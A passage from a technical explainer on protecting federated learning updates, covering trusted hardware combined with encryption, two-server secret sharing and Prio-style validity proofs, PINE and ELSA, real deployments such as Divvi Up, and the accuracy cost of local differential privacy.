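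An attacker with a forged report could pose as an approved training program and ask Google's key service for the keys to everything in storage. Eichner and colleagues at Google say that the first version of their system does not protect against side channels, physical attacks or flaws in the processor, and they recommend adding cryptography in case the hardware fails.

### Cryptography inside the hardware

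Google has since built such a combination for the SafetyCore statistics mentioned earlier. Gascón and Raykova explain that the server runs its part of the one-message protocol in a TEE, and small committees of phones help it decrypt only the total, which already includes noise.

The TEE and the encryption each make up for a weakness in the other. An attacker who breaks the TEE finds only encrypted contributions, because no individual's data ever appears in readable form in the server's memory. The TEE proves that the server follows the protocol, which cryptography alone can guarantee only with extra messages or proofs. An attacker has to defeat both layers to read one phone's data.

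But this combination gives up much of what makes TEEs attractive for training. The protocol can only add, so it can't run a whole training program on stored examples. The TEE also can't clip individual contributions, because it can't read them. Phones would have to clip their own updates or prove that the updates are short enough, as in any other secure aggregation protocol. These limits matter little for computing a few statistics, but a keyboard model would lose the flexible schedule behind Google's gains.

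### Splitting every update between two servers

With two servers, clients don't need special hardware or help from each other. Each client splits its update by additive secret sharing, sending one server a random vector and the other the update minus that vector. Either share looks completely random on its own.

| Client | Value | Share for server A | Share for server B (modulo 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
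| 1 | 5 | 19 | 18 |
| 2 | 7 | 30 | 9 |
| 3 | 11 | 4 | 7 |
| Sum | 23 | 21 | 2 |

Each server adds up its own column. They then combine the totals, and 21 + 2 gives 23, the sum of the three values.

Each client sends its shares once and can then leave. If it drops out before sending them, both servers leave it out of the sum, and nobody has to recover masks. The random share can be sent as a 16-byte seed, so the client uploads hardly more than one vector. In the keyboard example with 6,500 phones and 6.4 million parameters, each phone would send 23.2 MB to one server and 16 bytes to the other. The second server would expand the seeds into about 151 GB of random numbers per round, a small fraction of what the original SecAgg server would have to regenerate if 10% of phones dropped out.

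Privacy holds as long as the two operators don't pool their shares. A correct total depends on both servers being honest, because either can spoil it by adding a false number to its share. Fake clients also remain a problem, as in SecAgg. To protect a real phone among fakes, each server can add noise to its own total, in an amount sufficient for differential privacy. The protection then holds if at least one server is honest, and the combined noise is only √2 (about 1.4) times as large as the noise a single trusted server would add.

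### Checking an update that neither server can read

Two servers can also check a shared update with much simpler proofs than a single server needs. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh introduced this approach in their 2017 system, Prio.

Suppose a client holds the update (3, 4) and has to show that the squares of its entries add up to 25. It starts with the line $f(x) = x + 2$, which has the value 3 at $x = 1$ and 4 at $x = 2$. Squaring the line gives

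$$h(x) = (x + 2)^2$$

whose values at 1 and 2 are the squares 9 and 16. The client splits $h$ into shares for the two servers. They can work out shares of $f$ themselves from their shares of the update, and adding $h(1)$ and $h(2)$ gives them shares of 25.

The servers still have to check that $h$ is the square of $f$. They pick a random point that the client couldn't predict, such as $x = 10$, and test whether $f(10)^2 = h(10)$, which here means checking that $12^2 = 144$. A client that lies about a square has to send a curve other than $f^2$, and the two curves meet at no more than two points. In a real proof, $f$ also passes through an extra random point so that the test reveals nothing about the update.

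For a million parameters, the two curves could meet at up to about two million points. If the servers calculate with 64-bit numbers, a false claim would still pass the check only about once in nine trillion attempts. To show that the total is within the limit, the client shares the binary digits of the limit minus the total and proves that each is 0 or 1. If the total exceeds the limit, the difference is negative and no valid digits exist.

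As with the proofs for a single server, the sum of squares can wrap around, so a client could hide huge entries. Splitting every entry into binary digits prevents this but makes the upload 16 to 32 times as large. *PINE*, by Rothblum, Omri and colleagues (2023), reduces the increase to a few percent for updates with many entries. It combines the entries at random, adding some, subtracting others and leaving out the rest. An update whose true sum of squares is small almost always gives small results, while one with huge entries often gives results outside the permitted range. The client proves that enough of these results are in range, which takes far less data than a separate proof for each entry.

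*ELSA*, by Rathee, Shen and colleagues (2023), speeds up the checks differently, by having clients supply the related random numbers that let two servers multiply shared values quickly. These numbers usually take a lot of work to create. The servers verify them in case a client cheats. The team reports that ELSA runs up to 305 times as fast as RoFL, the single-server system described earlier. Protecting updates from a malicious server, rather than only an honest-but-curious one, added 7% to 25% to the running time.

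In both systems, honest clients clip their own updates and the servers reject any update that exceeds the limit, so modified software can't bypass the limit. The overhead is modest. If every parameter needs 64 bits for the proofs, a phone in the keyboard example would upload about 51 MB. Medians and Multi-Krum are still as difficult to compute as with a single server.

### Finding an independent second operator

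Engineers have used two-server systems mainly for statistics. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Apple and Google used Prio to measure how well their exposure notification apps worked. The Internet Security Research Group, a non-profit, ran one server, and the US National Cancer Institute ran the other. In 2023 Mozilla announced that it would use the same non-profit's service, Divvi Up, to collect statistics from Firefox. The Internet Engineering Task Force has worked on a standard, the Distributed Aggregation Protocol, so that organisations can run compatible servers. Researchers have proposed adding PINE to the proofs that the standard supports.

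These projects show that the method works at large scale for short reports. Training a model demands much more of the second operator, which has to process gigabytes per round and stay available for thousands of rounds. A company that wants to train keyboard models this way needs a partner willing to do that for weeks.

The second server's operator also has to be independent of the first. If one company runs both servers, a single manager or court order can combine the shares. Two organisations that rent machines from the same cloud provider, or give the same contractor access, are similarly vulnerable. The second operator should control its own keys and software updates, and refuse to release a total for too few clients. An operator that depends on the first company for its income may find it hard to refuse that company's requests.

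A group of hospitals can find two organisations to run the servers more easily than a phone company can. Two members, or a member and a university, can each run one, and they already have separate staff and legal duties. The group should choose two that the other members don't expect to collude. With only a handful of clients, the extra work for the servers is small.

### Noise on each device

The third substitute, local differential privacy, doesn't require trust in any server, but it is less accurate because the variances of the clients' independent noise add up. If each of $n$ clients adds noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the noise in the sum has standard deviation $\sqrt{n}\,\sigma$, while a trusted server would add noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ only once. With 6,500 clients, the error is therefore about 81 times as large.

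Adding clients reduces the error more slowly when each device adds its own noise than when a trusted server adds it. With $n$ clients, the error in the average update is $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ with noise on each device and $\sigma/n$ with a trusted server. To match a trusted server with 6,500 clients, a system with local noise would need 6,500², or about 42 million, clients in every round.

Noise also has to be added to every parameter. In the earlier setting, the noise per parameter is twice the clipping limit $C$, so for a model with 6.4 million parameters, each phone's noise is about 5,000 times as long as the longest permitted update. Summed over 6,500 phones, the noise is more than 60 times as long as the largest possible total of their updates. If a trusted server added the noise instead, it would be slightly shorter than that total. Eichner and colleagues describe the noise that each device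 would need as excessive.

Local noise works much better for a single simple question. Suppose each phone reports whether its owner used a feature, giving the true answer 73% of the time and the opposite answer otherwise. This gives every user a guarantee of ε = 1. The server can correct for the known share of false answers, which leaves an error in its estimate of about 1.2 percentage points with 6,500 phones and 0.1 with a million. If the server asks many questions, each answer needs more noise to keep the same overall guarantee.

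Adding noise on each device therefore suits a few counts or averages across millions of devices, or perhaps a very small model. Operators who use it for larger models usually have to accept a weaker privacy guarantee, as Apple did with its relaxed version.

Users still have to trust the software that adds the noise, and the company that receives the data usually supplies that software. Ge and colleagues cite a report that one component of Apple's differential privacy system was configured to upload data with no noise. Outsiders can in principle detect such a fault, because the software runs on devices they own.

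Malicious updates are hard to limit even though the server sees every upload. In the keyboard example, noise makes every honest upload about 5,000 times as long as the clipping limit. The server can reject anything much longer, but an attacker can leave out the noise and send a harmful update of the same length. That single update could move the model almost 80% as far as all 6,500 honest phones could if their updates all pointed in the same direction.
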